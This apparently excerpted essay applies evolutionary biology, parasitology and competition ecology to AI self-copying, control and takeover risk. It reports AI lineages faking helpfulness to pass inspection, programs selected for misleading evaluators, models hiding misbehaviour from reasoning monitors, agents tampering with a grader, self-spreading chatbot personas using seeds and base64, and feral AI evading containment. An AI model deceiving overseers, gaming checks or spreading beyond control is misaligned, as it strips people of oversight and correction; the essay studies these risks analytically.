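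People might also stop targeting their support at helpful AI systems. Finding out which systems are helpful takes money and effort, and people who never check can enjoy much of the benefit. Lo and Zhao model two inherited types of human, one that checks and one that supports AI indiscriminately. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the checkers leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. Checkers can survive only if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people are checking to begin with. With the table's values of *p* and *c*, no self-repair and checkers who are 95% accurate, about 79% of people would have to be checkers before selection favoured any help.

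The free-rider problem is real, but this is the least convincing part of the model. People don't usually inherit a willingness to inspect AI, and they have other ways to pay for services that benefit everyone. A country with food inspectors doesn't need most of its citizens to inspect food, and it doesn't rely on inspectors having more children than other people. A government could pay for AI inspectors through taxes, and the danger would then be that it cut their budget or hired bad ones.

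### What happens when controls end?

At present people can influence AI more directly, by deciding which systems to deploy. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces how many successors an instance leaves if people judge it to be self-copying. With no shocks and perfect judgement, helpful AI wins if this penalty is larger than the reduction in successors that comes from helping.

If people sometimes misjudge instances, a penalty can also be too harsh. In one example, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, faking help by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, and people misjudge one instance in ten. Honest helpers grow fastest if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, instances that ignore people grow fastest. Above it, fakers do, because they always pass inspection while honest instances are sometimes penalised by mistake.

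Some evidence suggests that AI systems respond to pressure in this way. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but learned to hide it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents together devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

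AI that honestly helps people can still become rarer once people lose control over which AI gets copied. If helping reduces an AI's copying by 5% per AI generation, people treat all AI alike, and 50 AI generations pass in each human generation, then within one human generation a fully helpful lineage shrinks to about 8% of its starting size relative to a lineage that puts all its effort into copying itself.

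The decline is much slower if people keep restoring helpful AI more often. In simulations of three such cases, the average helpful share stayed at 0.87 or more through the first human generation after controls ended, although its long-run values were between 0.20 and 0.48. Getting close to those values typically took 12 to 45 human generations, which is at least three centuries. People would have plenty of time to notice the change and respond, but they could infer little about the long-run share from decades of good behaviour. The costs and the technology are also unlikely to stay the same for that long.

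### AI systems that design their successors

Lineages in this model differ only in how often they help. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) considers systems that may design successors very unlike themselves. All possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. Each program has a fixed probability of designing each possible successor, and no line of descent ever returns to an earlier program. People don't choose the designs, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, and that amount is the program's fitness.

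Fitness doesn't necessarily rise. If every program can only design successors slightly worse than itself, the population gets steadily worse, because people have nothing better to choose. In the long run, a program's success depends on how fast its whole line of descendants multiplies, so a mediocre program can outcompete an excellent one by designing better successors.

Harris gets a more hopeful result by adding the assumptions that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as its parent and only ever copies itself. Locked copies preserve each improvement even if later designs are worse. Average fitness then approaches the highest level that any line of descent can reach, and almost the whole population ends up locked. Populations that became perfect copiers stopped improving in Hintze's experiments,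 but improvement continues in Harris's model because other programs keep producing new designs.

High fitness in AI programs is good for people only if people reward the right behavior. Suppose a program can earn up to 8 units of computing power by being useful and up to 3 by misleading the people who evaluate it. A program earns the maximum of 11 only by being as useful and as deceptive as it can. Harris proves that, under the locking assumptions, selection would push the population to this point if the two rewards add together and the two traits evolve independently. The result would change if evaluators often caught deceptive programs and cut off their computing power.

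Because of this result, Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the advantage of fooling human evaluators, but AI systems could still exploit flaws in the tests. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, no human judged the answers, yet charging the agents for length still bred agents that made arithmetic mistakes. Good behaviour on average may not be enough either, if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

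The model also leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour and the merging of code from different lineages. The last omission is important because developers borrow from one another all the time.

### Measuring human interests separately

Lo and Zhao's model measures what is good for people by counting them, while Harris's adds up the usefulness of each program. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proposes that evaluators choose a measure of human interests independently of AI fitness and track both. The human measure, *V*, could represent people's survival, autonomy, control over their own affairs or anything else that matters to them. With a suitable *V*, an evaluator could detect disempowerment even while the human population was still growing.

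Cadotte compares the problem to cancer. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster raises the fitness of that cell's lineage while harming the body.

It isn't even enough for fitter lineages to benefit people more on average, because a rare and harmful lineage could still expand quickly. Stopping AI from making copies without permission isn't enough either. In Cadotte's example, a population has no unauthorised copies, but *V* still falls by a fixed amount every generation until it passes the acceptable limit. The cause could be the authorised systems or a changing environment. Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating AI agents, but that would not prevent either.

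To show that controlling copies protects people, an evaluator needs to know how much harm each unauthorised copy can do and to set a separate limit for all other harm. Suppose an unauthorised copy lasts one generation and leaves half a successor on average. Together, it and its descendants average 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or two copies in total. If each copy reduces *V* by one point and people can tolerate a loss of 100 points, then 30 unauthorised copies and their descendants use up 60 points and leave 40 for all other harm. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that total harm can grow without limit if authorised systems keep producing unauthorised copies, even if each line of those copies dies out.

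Selection can also make a safety test out of date even if no system changes its behaviour. Suppose 90% of a population of AI systems makes unauthorised copies 1% of the time and the other 10% does so 10% of the time. The average rate is 1.9%. If the riskier type doubles relative to the safer one in each generation, the average rises to about 8% after five generations. An evaluator who measured both types correctly at the start would have underestimated the later risk.

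### What are the real numbers?

All these results depend on assumptions about costs, failure rates and human responses, and nobody knows what those will be. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of values in a version of their model without rewards or self-repair. Selection favoured enough help to sustain the human population in only 2.4% of them. When they used more favourable ranges for the frequency of shocks, the cost of helping, the accuracy of targeting and the amount of help people need, the figure rose to 99.7%. When they kept the original ranges but added a reward worth 20% of normal earnings, it rose to 36%. They stress that these percentages are not probabilities of human survival, since they depend on the ranges they chose.

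The frequency of shocks is especially hard to estimate. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that wipe out every AI instance except those people restore. Ordinary outages happen often, but a company usually restarts its whole service because it is losing money, without asking which copies had been good for humanity. If people responded to larger failures in the same way, they would be no more likely to restore helpful AI than other AI, so helping people would not make an AI more likely to survive these failures. Helpful AI would then need some other advantage, such as being paid for its help.

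## What does the comparison with viruses and parasites support?

Lo and Zhao's AI lineages resemble parasites in that they depend on somebody else to keep going. Only some parasites go easy on their hosts, though people often infer that they all do because a parasite dies if its host does. Whether a parasite goes easy depends largely on how it gets from one host to the next. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI that needed people would become gentler with them over time.

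People compare AI with viruses and parasites in three ways. A program that copies itself onto other machines is like a computer virus, and its host is a computer. An idea that a user picks up from a chatbot and spreads is like a parasite on human attention, and its host is a person. AI as a whole might also be like a pathogen, with humanity as the host. Evidence for one comparison may not apply to the others. For example, a chatbot can talk someone into a delusion without copying itself, so such a case is not evidence that AI programs can spread between computers.

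### When does harming the host stop a parasite from spreading?

Virulence is the harm a parasite does to its host. To see how it affects spread, epidemiologists use the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the average number of new hosts that one infected host infects when nobody is immune yet. A standard formula is

*R*₀ = *βN* / (*μ* + *α* + *γ*)

where *N* is the number of hosts that could catch the infection and *β* is how readily it passes to each of them. Infections end when hosts die of other causes (at rate *μ*), die of the infection (*α*) or recover (*γ*). The infection can spread only if *R*₀ is above 1.

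If nothing else changed, a deadlier strain would have a lower *R*₀, because its hosts would have less time to infect others. But a pathogen usually has to multiply inside its host to spread, and multiplying damages the host, so *β* and *α* tend to rise together.

The table compares three invented strains. Hosts recover at a rate of 0.10 per day, and deaths from other causes are rare enough to ignore.

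| Strain | New infections per day (*βN*) | Deaths per day from infection (*α*) | Share of hosts killed | *R*₀ | *R*₀ if each dead host infects four more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.18 | 0.02 | 17% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Medium | 0.40 | 0.10 | 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80% | 1.0 | 4.2 |

When only living hosts spread the infection, the medium strain, which kills half its hosts, does better than both the mild and the severe strains. Something similar happened in Australia after scientists released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years weaker strains had become more common, but the most common type still killed most infected rabbits.

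The last column shows what happens when a pathogen can also spread from dead hosts. Anthrax does this, because its spores survive in the soil around a carcass. The host's death then reduces the pathogen's spread much less, and the severe strain does best.

Killing its host may not reduce a pathogen's spread at all if the pathogen can persist in another species, called a reservoir host. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms, but it persists in dogs, bats and other animals, and people hardly ever pass it on. Its effect on people therefore makes almost no difference to its spread, so selection does not make it milder in them.

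The formula also leaves out timing. While an epidemic is growing, a strain that spreads quickly can outcompete one that would infect more hosts overall. Competition between strains inside the same host can favour virulence too, because a strain that exploits the host slowly may lose out to one that exploits it faster.

### Lopez's Spiral Personas

In spring 2025, people began posting on Reddit that their chatbots had woken up. Lopez (2025) reviewed hundreds, possibly thousands, of these accounts by hand for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. She found that the chatbots had adopted named personas that claimed to be self-aware and talked a lot about spirals and recursion. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas, and their loose shared creed is known as Spiralism.

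A typical case began with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for being warm and flattering. The user introduced the persona on Reddit, stopped posting about older interests, and let the persona write most of the posts. Many users and their personas then started a project. Some published "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, while others made "spores", collections of information that would let a particular persona continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Other projects included forums, campaigns for AI rights, and manifestos openly intended for the training data of future models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's follow-up from March 2026, found projects in about 30% of cases.

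Lopez tried a few of the seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. She also decoded a conversation between two personas that had switched to base64, an encoding that people can't easily read. The personas had agreed on rules against violence and coercion and drawn up a publicity plan, with three short posts a day on X and jobs for new recruits.

Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, but thinks most personas do cause harm, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Some readers asked what data supported this. Her claim is hard to judge from public posts, which show little about the rest of a person's life and leave out everyone who never posted. Lopez says that psychosis was the exception, and that the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it.

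### Is the persona the parasite?

Lopez treats the persona as the one acting, but Douglas (2026) argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the persona is only a symptom. He argues that the thing being copied is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and he compares it to a virus because it can't move or act by itself. The user isn't the parasite either, since the pattern spreads through the user.

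If Douglas is right, a persona's good intentions are weak evidence that it is safe. Kind people forward chain letters, and a persona could sincerely want to be someone's friend while belonging to a pattern that spreads by taking over that person's life. He adds that personas that appear to suffer, or really do, might spread better because people want to help them. He doesn't think this justifies ignoring what they say, but it would make their distress harder to interpret.

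Douglas then applies the biology of transmission to four ways such a pattern could spread. Three parasitologists read his post and found it broadly sensible from the perspective of their field.

| Route | How the pattern continues or spreads | What it needs from the user | Harm Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing relationship | The user keeps returning to the persona | Months of fairly normal life | Low, and possibly a benefit |
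| Platform evangelism | The user posts seeds and recruits others | Being well enough to post | Can be higher |
| Training-data seeding | A later model learns from what the user posted | An upload | Potentially the highest |
| AI to AI | One model's output becomes another's input | Nothing | Unclear, but nothing selects against harming people |

The comparison with biology fits the ongoing relationship least well. The relationship gives the pattern new conversations with the same person, so the pattern must spread some other way to reach anyone else. A persona with low virulence could also still be harmful. Douglas worries about personas that make users as devoted as possible while leaving them just able to function. Such a user might keep a job and stay healthy while letting the persona make most of their decisions.

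### How have the predictions held up?

Douglas made four main predictions:

- Within about a year, the pattern would split into strains specialised for different routes and different kinds of people.
- Traits that help it spread, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, would last longer than decoration such as spirals.
- If companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would appear, perhaps within months.
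- Very mild and very harmful cases would both persist, while those in between became rarer.

He also said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. He said the comparison with parasites would be less useful if individual personas used several routes at once.

So far the main change has been a decline. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within days after protests, and Futurism's *Not Ready to Say Goodbye* dates its final retirement to 13 February 2026. In March 2026 CivAI reported that about half of the accounts Lopez had been tracking had stopped posting about Spiralism since the first withdrawal. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, says posts fell sharply after the final retirement. It also says about half of Lopez's original accounts were still active,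 but this may be the same count CivAI reported, so it doesn't show that the number held steady until August.

AI personas are more varied than they were in 2025, though people designed much of that variety. In *Spiralware*, Pollak surveys commercial products that promise spiritual awakening through AI, including chatbots that pose as the user's higher self and imitations of famous gurus. One persona, the Architect, began in early 2025 as a free custom version of ChatGPT and is now a premium feature of a streaming service. Its creator also leads paid pilgrimages, where followers have consulted the Architect on a phone at Stonehenge.

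Pollak finds the products strikingly similar, given that their makers presumably didn't coordinate. Customers may be selecting for the same features, but that would be closer to breeding than to a parasite splitting into strains. Lopez's original cases are also evidence against specialisation, since a single pair would often spread seeds, run a forum and write for future training data.

The prediction about disguise is harder to test, because a well-disguised persona would probably not be counted. The campaign to save GPT-4o is at least suggestive of a parasite that gets its host to defend it. CivAI quotes the OpenAI employee "roon", who found it hair-raising that many of the messages asking for the model's return were clearly written by the model. But people also campaign for cancelled television programmes, and the model's second retirement went ahead.

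A test of the AI-to-AI route began in January 2026 with Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans can only watch. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) reports that the site had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, and that the agents seemed to have founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. With only about 62,000 posts, at least 95% of the accounts hadn't started a discussion. The religion suggests that a theme can catch on among agents, though the site's name may have prompted the lobsters. A shared joke also isn't evidence that patterns spreading between AIs become more harmful to people.

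Nobody seems to have measured whether cases of moderate harm have disappeared. Douglas was least sure about that prediction, and he acknowledged that strains might take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small. Even so, his comparison has done poorly on the test he set.

### Did training produce the behaviour?

One commenter on Douglas's post argued that these personas are a side effect of how developers train models and have little to do with Darwinian selection. Another thought that training a model to keep people engaged would teach it to produce vaguely spiritual nonsense, because some users love it. On this view, GPT-4o was like a cult leader who discovers that a certain kind of talk makes people like him.

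The timing fits this explanation. Lopez found almost no cases of this kind before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, just after an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of chatbots, found that in the ordinary chat interface GPT-5 pushed back more and flattered users less than GPT-4o did. It also found that a model's behaviour could reverse within two months, so a single test of a chatbot may be a poor guide to how the next version behaves.

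There is also evidence that the behaviour can arise without transmission. CivAI reports that it usually appeared in GPT-4o without a seed. According to TechRepublic, Lopez produced something similar in a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before Spiralism took off, so that model can't have learned it from the manifestos. If a future model talks about spirals, this alone won't show that the attempts to seed its training data worked.

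The outbreak may therefore have resembled food poisoning from a single kitchen more than influenza. Diners rarely infect each other, but new cases keep appearing until somebody closes the kitchen. If each case led to an average of 0.2 further cases, a hundred spontaneous cases would lead to only 25 others, and most of the outbreak would end when the source did. Nobody has measured the real figure, but Brinsa (2026) notes in *A Religion With No Church* that many Spiralist accounts attracted little or no engagement, which suggests that it was low.

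Training and selection can also work together. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to training that rewarded a playful style. Some of the rewarded answers contained the words, so the model used them more often. OpenAI then used model-written answers as further training examples, which strengthened the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the "Nerdy" personality associated with the habit. The trait spread because it happened to accompany a style that OpenAI was rewarding, which required no intent from the company or any persona.

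Douglas makes a similar reply to his critics. He compares the process to cultural evolution, in which people kept useful ways of preparing food without knowing why they worked. An AI might deliberately improve a seed, but users and other models would still determine which seeds spread. This is plausible, and the goblins are a good small example. But it doesn't support his stronger claim that the biology of transmission can predict which personas will be harmful, because a company can change the whole environment with one update.

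### Does imperfect containment breed resistance?

If a self-copying AI got loose, people would try to delete it. Müller and colleagues argue that any control that isn't fully effective will select for AI that can evade it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to stamp out for this reason.

Like any argument from selection, this one doesn't apply to perfect copies of a single program. If someone deleted 99% of the copies, the remaining 1% would be no harder to delete, unless something had changed them.

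Imperfect treatment doesn't always produce resistance in medicine either. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium that survives one will usually die from another. If each of three drugs fails against one bacterium in a million, and the resistances are independent, only one in a billion billion resists all three. Smallpox vaccination was never perfect, but it eradicated the disease before the virus evolved a way around it.

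This gives people a reason to combine different safeguards, such as limiting access to computing power, monitoring networks and deleting unauthorised copies. However, the calculation would be far too optimistic for an AI that could study the safeguards. Unlike bacteria, which have to wait for a lucky mutation, a capable AI could look for a solution and might find one plan that defeated all three safeguards. Their failures would then no longer be independent.

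Boudry expects a long arms race rather than a victory for either side, as has happened with computer viruses. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, and a new one may have the advantage for a while, but defenders have always caught up before it infected every computer. He thinks defenders could do the same with feral AI by using well-behaved AI systems to hunt it.

The WannaCry attack of 2017 fits this pattern. The program spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locked their files and demanded payment, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments. A security researcher greatly slowed its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running. Microsoft had published a fix for the weakness two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

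Self-copying programs have attacked computers for decades without taking over, which counts against the idea that one eventually must. This is weaker evidence about an AI that can improve its own methods, because people wrote WannaCry and it couldn't invent a new attack when somebody found its off switch. Criminals who demand a ransom also need victims who can pay, and a feral AI might not need them. But a large AI model would be much easier to find than a computer virus, which can hide in a tiny file, because the model needs so much computing power.

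Boudry says the arms race would fail only if a rogue AI improved so fast that nobody had time to respond. He finds this implausible, partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

### Can a parasite wipe out its host?

The formula for *R*₀ helps explain why this is rare. As hosts die, *N* falls, and the survivors become harder to reach. The medium strain in the table starts with an *R*₀ of 2.0, which falls to 1.0 once half the hosts are gone. Any further loss makes the infection start to die out. Boudry's generalisation is right about most parasites, but it has some survivorship bias, because a parasite that destroys its only host disappears too, leaving biologists to study mostly those that survived.

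Some exceptions are well documented. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* attacks the skin of amphibians and can stop their hearts. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 that were presumed extinct. Other researchers have questioned how they reached these totals, but have not disputed that the fungus has devastated many species. It can keep spreading when one species becomes rare because other amphibians carry it with less harm and its spores swim through water.

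Something similar probably happened on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, around 1900. Black rats arrived by ship carrying a blood parasite, and the island's native rats died out within about a decade. In 2008 researchers found the parasite's DNA in museum specimens of native rats collected after the ship's arrival, but not in earlier ones. The black rats survived and continued to host the parasite, so it could survive the native rats' extinction.

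For AI, a reservoir would be anything that let it keep running without people, such as robots that could repair power stations and make chips. Self-repair plays this role in Lo and Zhao's model. Today's AI has no such reservoir, so it would soon stop running without the people who maintain it.

AI's dependence on people therefore gives them some protection, but only a limited amount. Evolving AI could still do great harm before the loss of its human hosts slowed it down. An AI that could plan ahead might avoid this, but it might also plan to become independent of people. Even a dependent AI would only need people to stay alive and useful, so they could survive and still be unable to run their own affairs.

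The biology does not imply that AI will become milder as it spreads, because that depends on whether harming people slows its spread. It also does not make a takeover inevitable. People can lower *R*₀ by restricting which computers a program can reach, making the program harder to copy, or deleting copies sooner. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it controlled the servers and had not published the weights.

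Boudry mentions one exception to his reassurance in a footnote. Human hunters drove many large animals to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. He attributes this to the difference in intelligence and technology, and says feral AI would face benign AI as well as humans. But those hunters weren't parasites that depended on any one of these species, since they could eat something else.

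## What do past replacements and mergers of species support?

An AI that no longer needed people would be more like a rival species than a parasite. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels across most of England, and modern humans outlasted the Neanderthals. But rivals don't always replace each other. More than a billion years ago, two microbes merged, and every animal and plant descends from the combined cell.

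### The gorilla problem and the second species argument

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), as quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, defines the gorilla problem as whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Russell compares humans to the gorillas' ancestors, who about ten million years ago accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans.

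Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives the reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence gives people power over the world and over other species.
2. People will build systems with superhuman intelligence.
3. People therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than themselves.

This conclusion states a problem without predicting that people will fail to solve it. To argue that people would lose control, Russell adds the premises that machines will pursue fixed objectives and that people can't specify what they want completely and correctly. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, so a machine with a badly chosen objective could take power from people without being conscious or wanting to rule.

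Russell also says that AI's abilities vary too much between tasks to measure on a single scale of intelligence. If so, AI won't pass humans at a single moment, and it is unclear what "more intelligent" means in the comparison with gorillas. The argument still works if it is about the specific skills people use to stay in charge, such as planning, persuasion and making weapons.

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar case in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work. Ngo calls his case the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth:

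1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with human goals.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only that there is a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He says the last step also depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained it is, and how well people cooperate. Of the four claims, he is most confident in the first and least confident in the second, which is close to the claim Zador and LeCun reject.

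He also admits that he may have relied too much on comparisons with humans, who owe their success to a relentless drive to survive as well as to their intelligence. The history of species shows what intelligence did for animals that already had such a drive, so it is poor evidence about machines that might lack one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He likes the intuition but says the logic is very far from airtight. His longer study, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), notes that human control over other species has limits (people have been trying to get rid of rats for centuries) and that intelligence may not be the best explanation for the control humans do have.

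Neither Russell's argument nor Ngo's shows that humans would go extinct. Mountain gorillas fell to a few hundred in the 1980s and now number more than a thousand because people decided to protect them, but the gorillas have no more control over their future than before. An argument for human extinction needs a further premise, such as that AI would take resources people can't live without.

Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell warned that the race between companies could risk human extinction. Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* describes extinction as the most extreme possible result of losing control of AI, but it also quotes Russell as saying that people might coexist with AI indefinitely if its designers built in safety from the beginning.

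### When does one competitor exclude another?

Competitive exclusion happens when one species uses so much of what another needs that the other dies out. Ecologists describe it with equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. For *H* people and *A* units of AI, the equations are

growth of people = *r*ₕ × *H* × [1 − (*H* + *a* × *A*) / *K*ₕ]

growth of AI = *r*ₐ × *A* × [1 − (*A* + *b* × *H*) / *K*ₐ]

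Here *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are how fast the human and AI populations grow when each is small and has no competitors. *K*ₕ is the human carrying capacity, the largest number of people that the available resources could support without AI, and *K*ₐ is the same for AI without people. The number *a* is how much human carrying capacity one AI unit takes up compared with one person, and *b* is how much AI carrying capacity one person takes up compared with one AI unit.

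Suppose AI has grown to its full capacity and only a few people are left. *H* is then almost zero, so the bracket in the first equation is about 1 − *a* × *K*ₐ / *K*ₕ. The human population recovers only if this is positive, meaning *a* is less than *K*ₕ / *K*ₐ. If it is negative, the last people die out. By the same reasoning, a small amount of AI can spread among a full population of people only if *b* is less than *K*ₐ / *K*ₕ.

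| | *b* is less than *K*ₐ / *K*ₕ | *b* is more than *K*ₐ / *K*ₕ |
|---|---|---|
| ***a* is less than *K*ₕ / *K*ₐ** | Both persist | People exclude AI |
| ***a* is more than *K*ₕ / *K*ₐ** | AI excludes people | One excludes the other, depending largely on which starts out more numerous |

These conditions don't include growth rates, so AI that copied itself a thousand times faster would reach its full size sooner without changing whether people could persist beside it. That depends on whether AI at full size takes up everything that could have supported people.

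To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people or 1 trillion AI units, so that AI's carrying capacity is 100 times humanity's. Suppose also that people take nothing AI needs, so *b* is zero. AI then grows to 1 trillion units whatever people do. If each unit uses a thousandth as much of humanity's carrying capacity as one person does, there is room for 9 billion people. At five thousandths there is room for 5 billion, and at a hundredth there is room for none, because each unit's small effect is multiplied by a trillion.

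The equations leave out trade, law, planning and deliberate protection. Trade could make *a* smaller or even negative, for example if AI sold people a way to double their harvests. A law that reserved farmland for 2 billion people would keep that many alive for as long as somebody enforced it. Unlike squirrels, people could also see exclusion coming and limit the number of chips, although an AI might plan how to stop them. And AI might protect people for their own sake, as people protect gorillas.

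Even among animals, competition for food alone rarely explains why one species replaces another. Grey squirrels carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom harms them but often kills red squirrels. Where pine martens, which eat squirrels, have returned to parts of Ireland and Scotland, grey squirrels have declined and red ones have recovered. A third party can therefore reverse a replacement that looked inevitable. If AI were replacing people, the third party might be other AI systems.

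### Why did the Neanderthals disappear?

Neanderthals are a closer comparison, since they made tools, used fire and had brains about as large as ours. In a 2014 *Nature* paper, Tom Higham and colleagues estimated that Neanderthals disappeared from Europe between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans there for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

Researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals died out. In 2020 the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated Neanderthals and modern humans spreading across Eurasia as the climate changed. His model produced a realistic extinction only when modern humans were much better at exploiting food, and neither abrupt climate change nor interbreeding was enough to produce one.

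Other models can explain the Neanderthals' disappearance without assuming that modern humans were better at anything. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 with no modern humans present. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest. When the researchers added random swings in births and deaths, and the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population, populations of every size could die out within 10,000 years. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) assumed that the two groups were equally capable, and found that modern humans would still have eventually replaced Neanderthals through repeated migration out of Africa.

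Genetic studies support the idea that there were few Neanderthals. In 2024 Joshua Akey's group lowered its estimate of their breeding population from about 3,400 to about 2,400. The same year, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a Neanderthal from southern France whose lineage had been genetically isolated for about 50,000 years, although other Neanderthals lived within reach.

Modern humans and Neanderthals also had children together. Most people with ancestry from outside Africa get 1–2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Most of that DNA comes from interbreeding that Leonardo Iasi and colleagues (2024) date to between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Akey's group thinks that modern humans may have gradually absorbed the Neanderthals. Their disappearance could therefore have been partly a merger, although no separate Neanderthal population survived.

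This case shows that one population can replace a similar one without a war of extermination, and perhaps without being more intelligent. It is weak evidence for the gorilla problem, because nobody knows whether intelligence decided the outcome. It also doesn't suggest that humanity is fragile in the same way, since random swings in births could wipe out a few thousand people in scattered bands but not eight billion. The effect of numbers might still apply if AI systems came to vastly outnumber people and used the same resources.

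### What happened to the largest animals?

The loss of large ice-age animals is better evidence about extinction. A 2024 review by Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues found that of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing more than a tonne that lived 50,000 years ago, only 11 survive. They attribute the losses to people, because the species lost were mainly large, the losses occurred in very different climates, and earlier climate swings caused nothing comparable. Some researchers still give climate a larger role. Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021), for example, found that the decline of large animals in North America tracked changes in climate better than it tracked human numbers.

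New Zealand is a clearer case, because people arrived only about 700 years ago, long after the ice age. The moa, flightless birds that weighed over 200 kilograms at their largest, went extinct within about two centuries, while at most a few thousand people lived there.

Hunters can wipe out a slow-breeding species even if they kill few animals. Barry Brook and Christopher Johnson (2006) modelled the hunting of *Diprotodon*, an Australian relative of the wombat that could weigh more than two tonnes. In their model, the species died out within centuries if every ten people killed one or two young animals a year. The decline in any one lifetime would have been small, so the hunters might never have noticed it.

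A more capable species can therefore wipe out another without meaning to. Humans breed slowly too, and an AI that pursued some other aim might steadily reduce their numbers. Unlike *Diprotodon*, people keep records of births and deaths, so they would notice a decline. Russell and Ngo ask whether they could stop it.

### How is AI unlike a rival species?

The biggest weakness in the comparison with species is that people design AI, choose its training and test it, whereas mammoths had no influence over how humans evolved. This difference favours people. Carlsmith writes that people will control many aspects of how they build and empower intelligent agents, but adds that this control may not be adequate.

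AI also learns from human culture, so it might absorb people's moral ideas along with their languages, though human writing also includes advice on fraud and conquest. Neanderthals had far more in common with modern humans than any AI does, and even had children with them, but they still died out. Similarity can make competition worse, because species that live in the same way need the same things. AI doesn't compete with people for food, but it can already do many of their jobs.

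For now, people also have a protection that the moa lacked, because AI still depends on human industry.

Because AI doesn't eat, it also competes less directly with people for land, though it still needs electricity. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland and pasture per person. A solar farm of that size in a sunny place might average 60 kilowatts, enough for about fifty AI chips drawing 1.2 kilowatts each. If AI got its power from deserts, the sea or space, where people grow nothing, the two populations might hardly compete for land. But if farmland were cheaper to use, its owners would have to choose between feeding one person and running about fifty chips on each 0.6 hectares.

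### Would trade protect people?

Unlike squirrels, people and AI could trade with each other. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should specialize in the goods it can make while giving up less of other goods than its partner would, which economists call its comparative advantage.

Suppose that in an hour an AI unit can make either 100 designs or 10 meals, while a person can make only one design or one meal. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for each meal it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person cooks a meal and trades it to the AI for five designs, the AI saves five designs and the person ends up with five instead of one.

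This result guarantees that both sides gain compared with not trading, but the person may still not earn enough to live on. Suppose anyone can run another AI unit for $1 an hour, and it cooks ten meals in that time. Nobody will then pay a person more than 10 cents to cook a meal, so someone who cooks one meal an hour earns at most $1 in a ten-hour day. If food and rent cost $5 a day, that person can't cover them, even after gaining from trade.

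The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that wages could stay high if computing power remained scarce. If an AI unit could earn $1,000 an hour by designing things, then using it for an hour to cook ten meals would forgo $100 per meal, and a person could charge nearly that much. This holds while computing power is scarce, but such profits would encourage companies to build more chips until it no longer was, unless something limited the supply. Smith also recognised that demand from AI might raise the price of energy and other things people need, in which case a high wage might not buy much.

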